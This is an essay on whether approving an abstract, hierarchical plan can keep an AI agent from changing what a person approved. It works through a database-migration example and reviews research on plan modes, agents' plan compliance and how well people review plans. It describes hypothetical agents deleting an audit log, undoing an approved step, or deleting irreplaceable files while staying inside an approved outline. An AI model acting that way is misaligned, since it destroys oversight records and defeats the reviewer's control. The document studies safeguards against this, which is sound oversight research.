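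An abstract plan can also be refinable but lead to a poor solution. In another version of the puzzle, with one disk of each size, the player can move the medium and large disks together at a cost of 2, while every other move costs 1. At the top level, moving the large disk alone has a lower cost, but it leads to the usual seven-move solution. Moving the two disks together leads to a solution with a total cost of 4. A depth-first planner that commits to the lowest-cost abstract plan misses this solution. It examined 142 nodes, compared with 13 with Left-Wedge. Christer Bäckström and Peter Jonsson showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, planning with an abstraction hierarchy can be exponentially slower than planning without one.

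## Applying the guarantee to a plan that a person has approved

A person who gives an AI a long job often has no time to check every step, so they may approve an outline and let the AI fill in the rest. Tate (1994) described O-Plan, a planning system that let a user expand the plan and leave the details to the system. In *MarkovSim* (2026), an engineer approves a hierarchical plan for a simulation before an AI agent writes the code. When the AI fills in the details, it may change something the person approved.

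Ordered monotonicity seems to remove this risk. If the outline is an abstract plan in an ordered monotonic hierarchy, no refinement changes any literal at its level or above. The person would know this before the AI wrote any more steps. Nobody seems to have published this proposal, which is an inference from theorems that Knoblock proved to reduce search. The most similar published scheme is probably the one in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), where a person approves a formal description of the task and software checks that each new subgoal stays within it.

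Knoblock gives the example of designing a house, in which the designer settles the layout first, then the framing, then the location of fixtures and outlets. He points out that these levels are useful only if choosing the outlets never means changing the layout. A client who has approved the layout also wants it to stay the same, though for a different reason.

The person approves a justified plan at some level i. This settles the literals at level i and above, however many levels lie below, and the AI decides the rest. The person can also choose i. At a lower level, the person reads more steps and leaves fewer to the AI, and at level 0 the person reads the whole plan.

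### Moving a database

Suppose an AI has to move a company's data to a new server, and it has five operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Migrate | service stopped; backup made; access | data moved |
| Stop service | access | service stopped |
| Make backup | disk free; access | backup made |
| Free disk | access | disk free |
| Grant access | none | access |

At the start, none of these literals is true. The goal is "data moved".

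Each operator has only one effect, so all the constraints from Restriction 1 come from the precondition rule:

- "Data moved" is no lower than "service stopped", "backup made" or "access".
- "Backup made" is no lower than "disk free" or "access".
- "Service stopped" and "disk free" are no lower than "access".

These constraints contain no loop, so every literal can have its own level. "Service stopped" can go anywhere between "data moved" and "access". Here is one of the possible hierarchies:

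| Level | Literal | Plan at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | data moved | migrate |
| 3 | service stopped | stop service; migrate |
| 2 | backup made | stop service; make backup; migrate |
| 1 | disk free | stop service; free disk; make backup; migrate |
| 0 | access | grant access; stop service; free disk; make backup; migrate |

Suppose the person approves the three-step plan at level 2. The AI then inserts two steps, which change only "disk free" and "access". By Theorem 1, no other refinement could have changed the three approved literals either.

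The approval also fixes the order of the three steps. The plan would still be correct under the operators if the backup came first, but a backup of a running service would miss any data customers entered afterwards. The person may have chosen the order for this reason, and every refinement has to keep it.

However, the person has not seen the step that gives the AI access to the database, which many reviewers would want to see first. The precondition rule puts "access" at the bottom because every other operator needs it. Moving it to the top would force the other four literals up with it, leaving only one level in the hierarchy. A reviewer who wants to approve "access" therefore has to approve the complete plan.

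### The audit log

Now suppose Free disk makes room by deleting the audit log, the record of who did what on the system. The operator then has two effects, "disk free" and "log deleted". The effects rule puts both on the same level, so "log deleted" is on level 1, below everything the person approved. The AI can therefore delete the log without changing any approved literal.

The obvious response is to move the log to the top level, but it can't move alone:

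- "Disk free" has to move up with it, because one operator changes both.
- "Backup made" has to be at least as high as "disk free", so it moves up too.
- "Data moved" has to be at least as high as "backup made", and it is already at the top.

All four literals are now on the top level, with "service stopped" and "access" below. The abstract plan at the top is to free the disk, make the backup and migrate. The person can now see the step that deletes the log and can refuse to approve it, but they have more to read. (They could get the same information from the original hierarchy by approving the plan at level 1 instead of level 2.)

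Under Fink and Yang's theorem, any hierarchy that is ordered monotonic for the whole domain must have all the effects of an operator on one level, whether or not Knoblock's algorithm generated it.

Restriction 2, the looser version for a single problem, doesn't help either. When the goal is "data moved", deleting the log is an irrelevant effect, so the log may go below "disk free" but still not above it. The hierarchy depends on how the operators affect each other, regardless of how important the reviewer thinks the log is.

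The reviewer can also add "log exists" to the goal. The approved three-step plan then has no refinement, because the only way to free the disk deletes the log and no operator restores it. The AI has to report that it can't complete the plan, which is much better than deleting the log. But a goal only has to hold at the end, so if the AI also had an operator that started a new log, it could delete the old one, make the backup and finish with an empty log.

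Another option is to replace the AI's Free disk operator with one that attaches a second disk. No operator would then change the log, so the log could go on any level, including the top.

### What can still go wrong

Suppose that Free disk deletes the log but its description lists only "disk free". Under Restriction 1, nothing then appears to affect the log. If the starting state includes the log, it counts as static, and ALPINE puts static literals at the top. The reviewer would see the log among the most firmly settled facts, even though the AI would delete it when it ran Free disk.

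Mistakes like this are easy to make. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), side effects that don't stop an agent from finishing its task are typically difficult to identify at design time. Deleting the log is one such effect, because the migration works just as well without the log. If the description of Stop service had been wrong instead, the first failed migration would probably have revealed the mistake.

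The model also leaves out changes that the AI doesn't cause. For example, many servers run a monitoring program that restarts a service when it stops. If the program restarts the service during the backup, "service stopped" becomes false even though the AI has inserted no steps. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because it covers only the steps in the plan.

A different problem arises when the AI adds steps that serve no purpose. Suppose it can also start the service, and it writes this plan:

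grant access; stop service; free disk; make backup; start service; stop service; migrate

Every precondition holds, the plan reaches the goal, and the three approved steps appear in the right order. But the service runs again for a while after the backup, so the backup doesn't contain what customers enter during that time. If the migration then fails, the company could lose those entries.

The plan changes an approved literal twice. Theorem 1 does not apply to it because, like the robot's plan that flicks switch B off and on again, it breaks the purpose condition. PRODIGY would never produce this plan because it inserts steps only for unmet needs, but a language model that writes out a plan as text has no such restriction built in. A program could reject any plan with an inserted step that it cannot trace to a need below the approved level, but only after the plan has been written.

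The third problem remains even if the operators are complete and every step has a purpose. The AI can leave all the approved literals unchanged and still choose a harmful way to carry out the details. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with a case like this. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. In the migration, the AI could free disk space the same way. Similarly, "access" is true whether the AI gets a password that expires in an hour or opens the database to everyone in the company.

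These choices don't violate ordered monotonicity, because an abstract plan is meant to leave the details open. The client who approved the layout of the house can be sure that the electrician won't move a wall, but can't conclude from this that the wiring is safe. The reviewer's approval of the outline therefore shouldn't count as approval of the methods. A reviewer who cares about the method needs to approve a plan that includes it, or forbid the methods they object to.

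### Checking one plan

A simpler safeguard is to check the plan after the AI has written it. The reviewer lists the protected literals, and a program rejects the plan if any inserted step changes one of them. This is the condition that defines an ordered refinement, applied to a single plan instead of every possible one.

The check needs no hierarchy, so the reviewer can protect the log without also protecting "disk free" or "backup made". It also catches the plan that restarts the service, because the extra steps change "service stopped". The check takes very little time. In the migration, the two inserted steps have three effects in total, so with four protected literals the program makes at most 12 comparisons.

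Weld and Etzioni built a similar check into a planner. A user can give it constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement such as "the log exists". A plan satisfies the constraint if

for every step j, whenever C is true in the initial state, C is also true after step j

When the planner considers adding an action, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint. The comparison takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. If it finds a conflict, the planner has four options. Suppose that the constraint is "the log exists or the archive has a copy", and that the planner wants to use Free disk:

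- **Disavow.** If the log was already gone at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
- **Confront.** If the action deletes the log only under some condition, for example when the log is larger than a gigabyte, the planner can make sure that this condition is false.
- **Evade.** The planner can copy the log to the archive first, so that the constraint still holds after the deletion.
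- **Refuse.** Otherwise, it has to look for another way to free the disk.

Evading is especially useful because it corrects the plan instead of rejecting it. If no option works, the constraint takes priority over the goal and the agent leaves the job undone. Weld and Etzioni also describe a weaker constraint, restore(C), which only has to hold at the end of the plan and has lower priority than the goal. It suits tidying up, such as compressing a file again after reading it.

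A set of dont-disturb constraints can never be inconsistent, because each one only forbids making things worse than they were at the start. A reviewer can therefore add constraints without checking for contradictions. But the constraints protect only what was true at the start, so they don't protect every approved literal. For example, "service stopped" is false at the start, so dont-disturb would not keep the service stopped during the migration. A constraint to keep the service running would rule out the approved step that stops it. For an approved plan, it makes more sense to check only the inserted steps and let the approved steps change whatever the person agreed to.

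The main disadvantage of checking a single plan is that it gives no assurance in advance. In the migration, every way of completing the approved plan deletes the log, but the reviewer would learn this only after the AI had produced a plan and the program had rejected it. If the AI changes its plan, the program also has to check the new one, whereas Theorem 1 covers both.

The check also depends on the listed effects, just as ordered monotonicity does. Weld and Etzioni require every action's description to list all the changes that the action makes, and they assume that the agent is the only cause of change. If the description of Free disk leaves out its effect on the log, the check will pass the action.

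The timing of the check also matters. If the AI carries out each step immediately after choosing it, it may stop the service before discovering that it has no acceptable way to free the disk. Checking the whole plan before the first step avoids this, but an AI that uses online tools often can't write the whole plan in advance because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, describe a working system that has to deal with this. The system turns each software tool in a list into an operator, with the tool's inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and an ordinary planner finds an abstract plan. This plan records which kinds of information are available, but not their values. They credit the idea behind these abstract plans to Sacerdoti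 and to Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang.

In their example, a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The abstract plan has five steps: look up a city, work out a date, and get three forecasts. One lookup is enough at this level because it makes "latitude available" true, and the plan doesn't record which city the latitude belongs to. When the system carries out the plan, a language model adds a step to look up Nice and another to work out the second date, for a total of seven steps.

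The system checks each group of added steps before running it. A group can have at most four steps, and each must be able to contribute, directly or through other steps, to something that a requested result needs. The added steps and the rest of the plan must also work when run in that order. The language model can't add, remove or reorder the steps that deliver the requested results.

These rules resemble the purpose condition but are weaker. As Shrestha and colleagues point out, the system can't determine whether an added step is necessary, so a second lookup for Paris would pass just as the lookup for Nice would. The rules also protect only what the rest of the plan needs. If a step deleted an audit log that no later step used, the plan would still work and the check would allow it.

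The example also shows that an abstract literal can stay true but be misleading. "Latitude available" remains true even if the system uses the coordinates of Paris to get the forecast for Nice. A language model checks for such mistakes after each call. That is soon enough for a forecast, but Shrestha and colleagues note that checking afterward can't undo an action that has already changed the wrong thing.

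### Abstractions that a person defines

Both ordered monotonicity and the single-plan check use the literals already in the operators. A person can instead write the abstract description in whatever terms matter to them and prove that it fits the detailed one. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) develops a general method for this using the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world.

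In the example, a shipment has to get from a warehouse to a café. The abstract description has two actions, taking a route and delivering the shipment. The detailed description has individual roads, road closures, unloading and signatures. The designer writes a mapping that connects the two. It gives each abstract action a small program of detailed steps, so "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature". It also defines each abstract fact in detailed terms, so "delivered" means "unloaded and signed for".

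The abstract description is sound if every world that fits the detailed description has a matching world that fits the abstract one. To match, the two worlds must agree on all the abstract facts at the start. An abstract action must also be possible exactly when its program can run, and the two worlds must match again after both have been carried out.

A sound abstraction has two properties that are useful for approving plans:

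- Every way of carrying out an abstract plan leads to the same abstract facts. If one way achieves the goal, they all do.
- If the abstract description guarantees that a plan is possible and achieves the goal, some way of carrying it out exists. When the detailed description is complete, a planner can work out the abstract actions one by one and never has to backtrack.

Ordered monotonicity doesn't guarantee that every abstract plan has a refinement, so a person can approve a plan that has none. This can't happen with a sound abstraction, provided that the abstract description guarantees that the plan can be carried out and doesn't merely allow it. In the example, priority shipments aren't allowed to take route B, but the abstract description doesn't include whether the shipment has priority. It therefore allows a plan that uses route B, while the detailed description rules that plan out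 because this is an express shipment, which has priority.

The method also gives a better answer to the problem of the audit log. Suppose the AI can free the disk by deleting the log or by attaching a second disk, and the reviewer wants the log, but not disk space, to appear in the abstract description. A single abstract action called "back up" would not be sound, because some ways of carrying it out delete the log and others don't. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest splitting an action in such cases:

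| Abstract action | Detailed steps | Abstract facts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Back up, deleting the log | grant access; free disk; make backup | backup made; log deleted |
| Back up to a second disk | grant access; attach disk; make backup | backup made |

The reviewer now sees the choice that matters to them and never has to think about disk space. This is impossible in Knoblock's hierarchies, because the log can't be on a higher level than "disk free".

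To get this advantage, somebody has to write the abstract description and the mapping, and then prove that they fit the detailed description. Banihashemi and colleagues reduce the proof to three conditions: the abstract starting facts must be correct, the abstract preconditions must hold exactly when the programs can run, and the abstract effects must match what the programs do. The last two must hold after every possible sequence of abstract actions. The AI is also limited to the programs in the mapping, while under ordered monotonicity it can combine the operators in any way that serves the plan.

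The protection is weaker in one respect than that of an ordered refinement, because the two descriptions only have to match at the end of each abstract action. A program for making a backup could start a stopped service for a minute and stop it again, steps that an ordered refinement can't include. The abstraction could still be sound, because the abstract facts would be the same before and after.

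Banihashemi and colleagues also show how to translate an agent's detailed actions back into abstract ones, so that software can describe the agent's progress to a client or manager. For example, if the agent has driven along two particular roads, the program reports that it has taken route A. The translation is unique only if no sequence of detailed steps that completes one abstract action also completes or begins another. A reviewer could use this translation to follow the AI's progress through the approved plan.

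*Soteria* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that handle customer requests. Each standard procedure, such as cancelling a reservation or paying a refund, becomes a sub-plan with a contract that describes what it needs and what it guarantees. The planner only combines these sub-plans. A reviewer could read the combined plan without the steps inside each procedure, but would not know that a particular fact was safe unless a contract or some other rule covered it.

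Language models can do some of the work of writing an abstraction. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, GPT-4o was almost always right when it only had to leave out a detail, such as the view from a hotel room, with a perfect average score on nine of ten test domains. When it had to replace several alternative sequences of actions with single actions, its average scores for the changes it needed to make were between 44% and 70%. Newer models would probably do better, but the procedure didn't ask for a mapping, and nobody formally proved that the results were sound. GPT-4o's plain-language explanations of its choices also sometimes didn't match the abstraction, which would be a serious problem for a reviewer who read only the explanation.

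*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) defines a weaker standard for abstractions generated by language models. An abstraction is approximately sound if it is sound for every problem in some finite set. A solution to the abstract problem then works for every problem in that set. If the set contained only migrations with plenty of free disk space, the abstraction could meet this standard without anyone learning what the AI does when the disk is full.

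## Whether current AI agents meet the conditions

For ordered monotonicity to protect an approved outline, a program needs a complete list of each action's effects, and the agent may add steps only to meet needs that the outline left open. Nobody else may change the approved facts while the agent works. The person must read the outline well enough to understand what they are approving. Coding agents are a good test case because many already ask a person to approve a plan before they start.

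### What people approve today

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then writes a plan without editing the source code. The user can change the plan in a text editor, ask for more planning, or approve it. When approving the plan, the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews its actions instead.

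Approval therefore determines how closely anyone watches the agent's next actions, but it doesn't ensure that those actions follow the plan. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to result from hostile content the agent has read. The instructions for approving a plan don't mention comparing later actions with it. In the database migration, restarting the service after the backup could look like a normal part of the job, so a check against the request might allow it even though it undoes something the user approved. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users can also add rules that block particular tools in every mode, which is one way to forbid a method they object to.

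Other developers' plan modes look similar. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan, which the user approves in a preview before the agent edits anything. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends a plan mode in which the Codex agent gathers context and asks questions before writing code.

In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects and found 85 saved plan files, averaging 876 words. The sample is lopsided, since 66 of the files came from one project. Of the 85 files, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on files and locations, and 40 on testing. One plan, for moving a project's automated tests to a new service, requires the new tests to work before the old ones are removed. This fixes an order, as an abstract plan does, but none of the nine kinds of content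 they identified is a list of what each step changes.

Steps written in ordinary language don't specify their effects. "Free up disk space" could mean deleting the audit log or attaching a second disk, so no program can compute abstraction levels from it.

Some developers come closer to meeting the conditions. Before prompting the agent, a developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) writes a "change contract" that lists "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch." A program could compare the allowed files with the files the agent actually changed. This would be much like the check of a single plan, with files in place of literals. However, a change to an allowed file can have effects elsewhere; for example, one line in a configuration file might turn off logging for the whole system.

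### Whether agents keep to the plan

A refinement has to contain every approved step in the approved order, and agents don't reliably manage this. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in real software. The standard instructions give it an unenforced four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the bug, and validate the fix.

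The four models tested strayed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the plan but often left out phases or changed their order. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. Repeating the plan to the agents every five steps reduced violations and helped them fix more bugs. On a harder set of problems, compliance fell by 13% on average.

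The study's compliance score is more lenient than Knoblock's definition in one way and stricter in another. An agent that goes straight from finding the code to fixing it, without reproducing the bug or validating the fix, still scores about 0.63 out of 1 under its formulas. Knoblock's definition would not count this run as a refinement, because two of the four steps are missing. But the score also penalizes any kind of step outside the plan, whereas a refinement may add steps that the plan needs. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an added step undoes an approved fact, and there seem to be no published figures for this. It also used the same plan for every bug, and today's best models are considerably stronger than the four it tested.

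The results for standing instructions are somewhat similar. Many projects contain a file of written rules for agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked such rules against 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 projects, using a small program for each rule to test whether a change complied. Agents complied more often than not, but the results split sharply between rules they followed consistently and rules they never followed. A reviewer who writes "never delete the audit log" can't tell in advance whether agents will follow that rule.

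### Writing the operators automatically

A person could write operators for an agent with ten tools. But a coding agent can run any shell command, so nobody can describe all its actions beforehand, and a language model would probably have to write many of the descriptions. Researchers test whether language models can do this with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems. A PDDL domain file contains the operators, and a problem file contains the starting state and the goal.

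Language models already translate goals into PDDL well. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six were more than 92% correct, and the best reached 96%. This would help with Restriction 2, which starts from the goal. But the result may not extend to operators, because an operator must also list side effects, while a goal contains only what somebody wants.

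Models make mistakes when they write operators' preconditions and effects. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote PDDL for a simulated household and corrected it when a planner or the simulation reported an error. The paper examined 27 errors from failed runs. Syntax errors were relatively easy to fix because the planner reported them clearly. Most simulation errors were missing or wrong preconditions or effects, such as omitting the requirement that the robot hold an object before putting it down. Many mistakes in the operators had no effect during the run, and some were present even in runs that succeeded.

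*ProRAC* (2025) reports two mistakes that models make when they work out what an action does. When an action affects several objects, a model sometimes updates only some of them. Models also sometimes assume preconditions that an action doesn't have, and then treat a possible action as impossible.

### Which mistakes break the guarantee

Omitting an effect or precondition is a much more serious mistake than listing a superfluous one. Under Restriction 1, each listed effect and precondition can add arrows to the constraint graph, so an omission can leave out a necessary arrow. A superfluous entry can only add unnecessary arrows, which never make a hierarchy unsafe.

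| Mistake in the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing effect | The guarantee can fail without any warning |
| Missing precondition | The step fails when the agent runs it, and the agent's way of fixing this may change an approved literal |
| Superfluous effect | The protection holds, but there may be fewer levels, and a plan may rely on an effect that never occurs |
| Superfluous precondition | The protection holds, but there may be fewer levels, and the planner may miss a workable plan |

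A missing precondition can cause an error that somebody may notice, whereas a missing effect gives no such warning. Suppose that Free disk uses a cleanup tool that works only while the service is running, and that its description omits this. The agent stops the service, tries to free the disk and gets an error. It may then restart the service, which changes an approved literal.

The chance of an omission also grows with the number of operators. If each operator's description has a 5% chance of missing an effect, independently of the others, a set of 20 descriptions has a 64% chance of containing at least one omission.

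The usual tests are poorly suited to finding them. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 23 domains that tests only whether the resulting plans can be carried out, and it does not claim that the generated operators are equivalent to the originals, so a description of Free disk that omitted the log would pass. Silveira and Martins (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found the same weakness in tests of problem files, since a file can be readable and solvable but misrepresent the starting state or the goal. Their system combines a validator, a language model acting as critic, and repeated repair. Even so, whether a planner could solve a generated problem was often a poor guide to whether the problem matched the reference version.

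Comparing the operators directly with a reference is a better test. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) does this for 32 action descriptions and turns the differences in preconditions and effects into a similarity score. But a single score can't show whether a model left out an effect or added one, and a company with a new task has no reference to compare with.

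### What correction adds

People can also correct operators by supplying test plans, some that should work and some that should fail. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave language models flawed domains to repair. When the models could not see the test plans, the best one had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. However, the repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% in one domain. When the models could see the plans, the best average was 92%.

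A domain could pass every test and still omit a side effect. Exposing the problem with Free disk would require a test in which the agent frees the disk and then reads the log, and only someone who already suspected that the log was at risk would think to write that test.

Asking a language model to look for mistakes hasn't worked well either, at least with older models. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a model judged whether PDDL domains contained semantic errors, such as a missing precondition or contradictory effects. It was right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Newer models would probably do better. There seem to be no comparable figures for human experts who check machine-written operators.

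Another approach is to observe what actions do. In *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025), when an action fails in a simulation, a language model compares the observed effect with the expected one and may revise the operator. Free disk wouldn't trigger this comparison when it deletes the log, because the action doesn't fail. A stricter version would run every action on a copy of the system and compare the copy's full state before and after. That would reveal the deleted log, but not effects that occur only under untested conditions.

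Superfluous effects are much safer than missing ones, so it also makes sense to err on the side of listing too many. Several models could describe each action independently, and the program could draw arrows for every effect that any of them listed, while the planner relied only on effects that all of them listed. This would catch an omission unless every model made it, but the extra arrows would increase the risk of collapse.

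### How well people review plans

Even if the operators are right and the agent keeps to the outline, the person may still approve a bad outline. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people improve an agent's plans, in an experiment with 248 participants. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions during execution, some could do both, and some neither. Participants earned a bonus for good plans and correct results.

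The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. Where the table gives two ratings after editing, each is the average for one group of participants.

| Task | Rating of the original plan | Rating after editing | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
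| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% | 22% |

Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan put two transactions into one step and the agent could carry out only one of them. But on average, people made all three of the correct plans worse. Across the six tasks, the agent got 54% of the results right when people weren't involved and 56% when they were involved in both stages, which wasn't a significant difference. Most people did edit the plans when they could, with 104 of 121 changing at least one.

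Participants were also poor judges of the flawed plans. Of those who saw a plan but couldn't edit it, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. Being able to edit didn't significantly improve their judgment on any task. Involvement in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

The trip to Japan is the most relevant case for ordered monotonicity. The plan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Ordered monotonicity doesn't cover such choices. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level detail.

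A more recent study used a better model and shorter plans. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel that limits the agent's plans to seven one-sentence steps without technical details. Each of 24 participants did one task with it and one without. Only 10 changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly in the interface. The finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without it, but participants preferred the plan mode, and 14 praised being able to edit the steps.

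The agent's questions seem to have mattered more than the plan. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, and 44% of their requirements came up in those answers, while only 7% of their new requirements came up when they read a plan. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget, so the study can't show whether people would catch a dangerous step. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have gone along with the agent's priorities.

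Some results are more encouraging. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. This favors settling the plan before the agent starts, when a guarantee about refinements would be useful.

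An outline also reduces the number of approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many prompts start to approve them without looking. It also describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries. A computed hierarchy offers some protection against such summaries, since a program can produce the outline by dropping literals from the full plan and the agent doesn't choose the wording. None of these experiments used such an outline, so it is unknown whether people would review it better.

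### Uncertain outcomes and other actors

Real commands sometimes fail, and real agents share their systems with other people and programs. Knoblock's theory allows for neither.

Uncertain outcomes are the easier problem. We can treat an effect that occurs by chance as if it always occurred, as ALPINE does with conditional effects. If the description of Free disk lists every possible outcome, the effects rule puts them all on one level, and the proof of Theorem 1 holds whichever outcome occurs. The same reasoning covers any steps the agent adds to retry, since they too are meant to achieve literals below the approved level.

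This has limits. Almost any command could conceivably crash the server, and listing that outcome for every operator would put nearly everything on one level, so somebody has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to include. The approved steps can also fail. If the migration stops halfway, the rest of the outline may no longer lead to the goal, and the person would then have to approve a new one.

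Agents also often start without knowing everything about their surroundings, as o3-mini did in the simulated household. Discovering another room or disk doesn't change the levels under Restriction 1, because they depend only on the operators. Discovering that an operator has another effect may change them. A program could then add the new arrows and check whether the existing levels still satisfy the constraints. If they don't, the agent should stop and show the person the outline again.

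Changes from outside are harder to handle, because no arrangement of levels can stop a monitoring program from restarting the service. The agent can only notice the change and react. If it stops the service again, it adds a step that changes an approved literal. An ordered refinement can't contain such a step, even though the reviewer would probably want the agent to take it.

Some agents make a new plan partway through a task. The one described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gets full access to its tools once the user approves a plan, and it can call its planner again when a test fails or the task turns out to be larger than expected. Any guarantee for the approved outline then no longer holds, unless the new plan keeps all the approved steps or the user approves the new plan too.

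Isolation makes the world more nearly closed. Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before it acts, from sandboxes, which limit what an action can reach once it runs. If the agent works on a private copy of the database and has no write access to the audit log, it can't delete the log, even if the description of Free disk is incomplete. Other users can't interfere with the copy either. But the company eventually has to migrate the live database while customers are still entering data.
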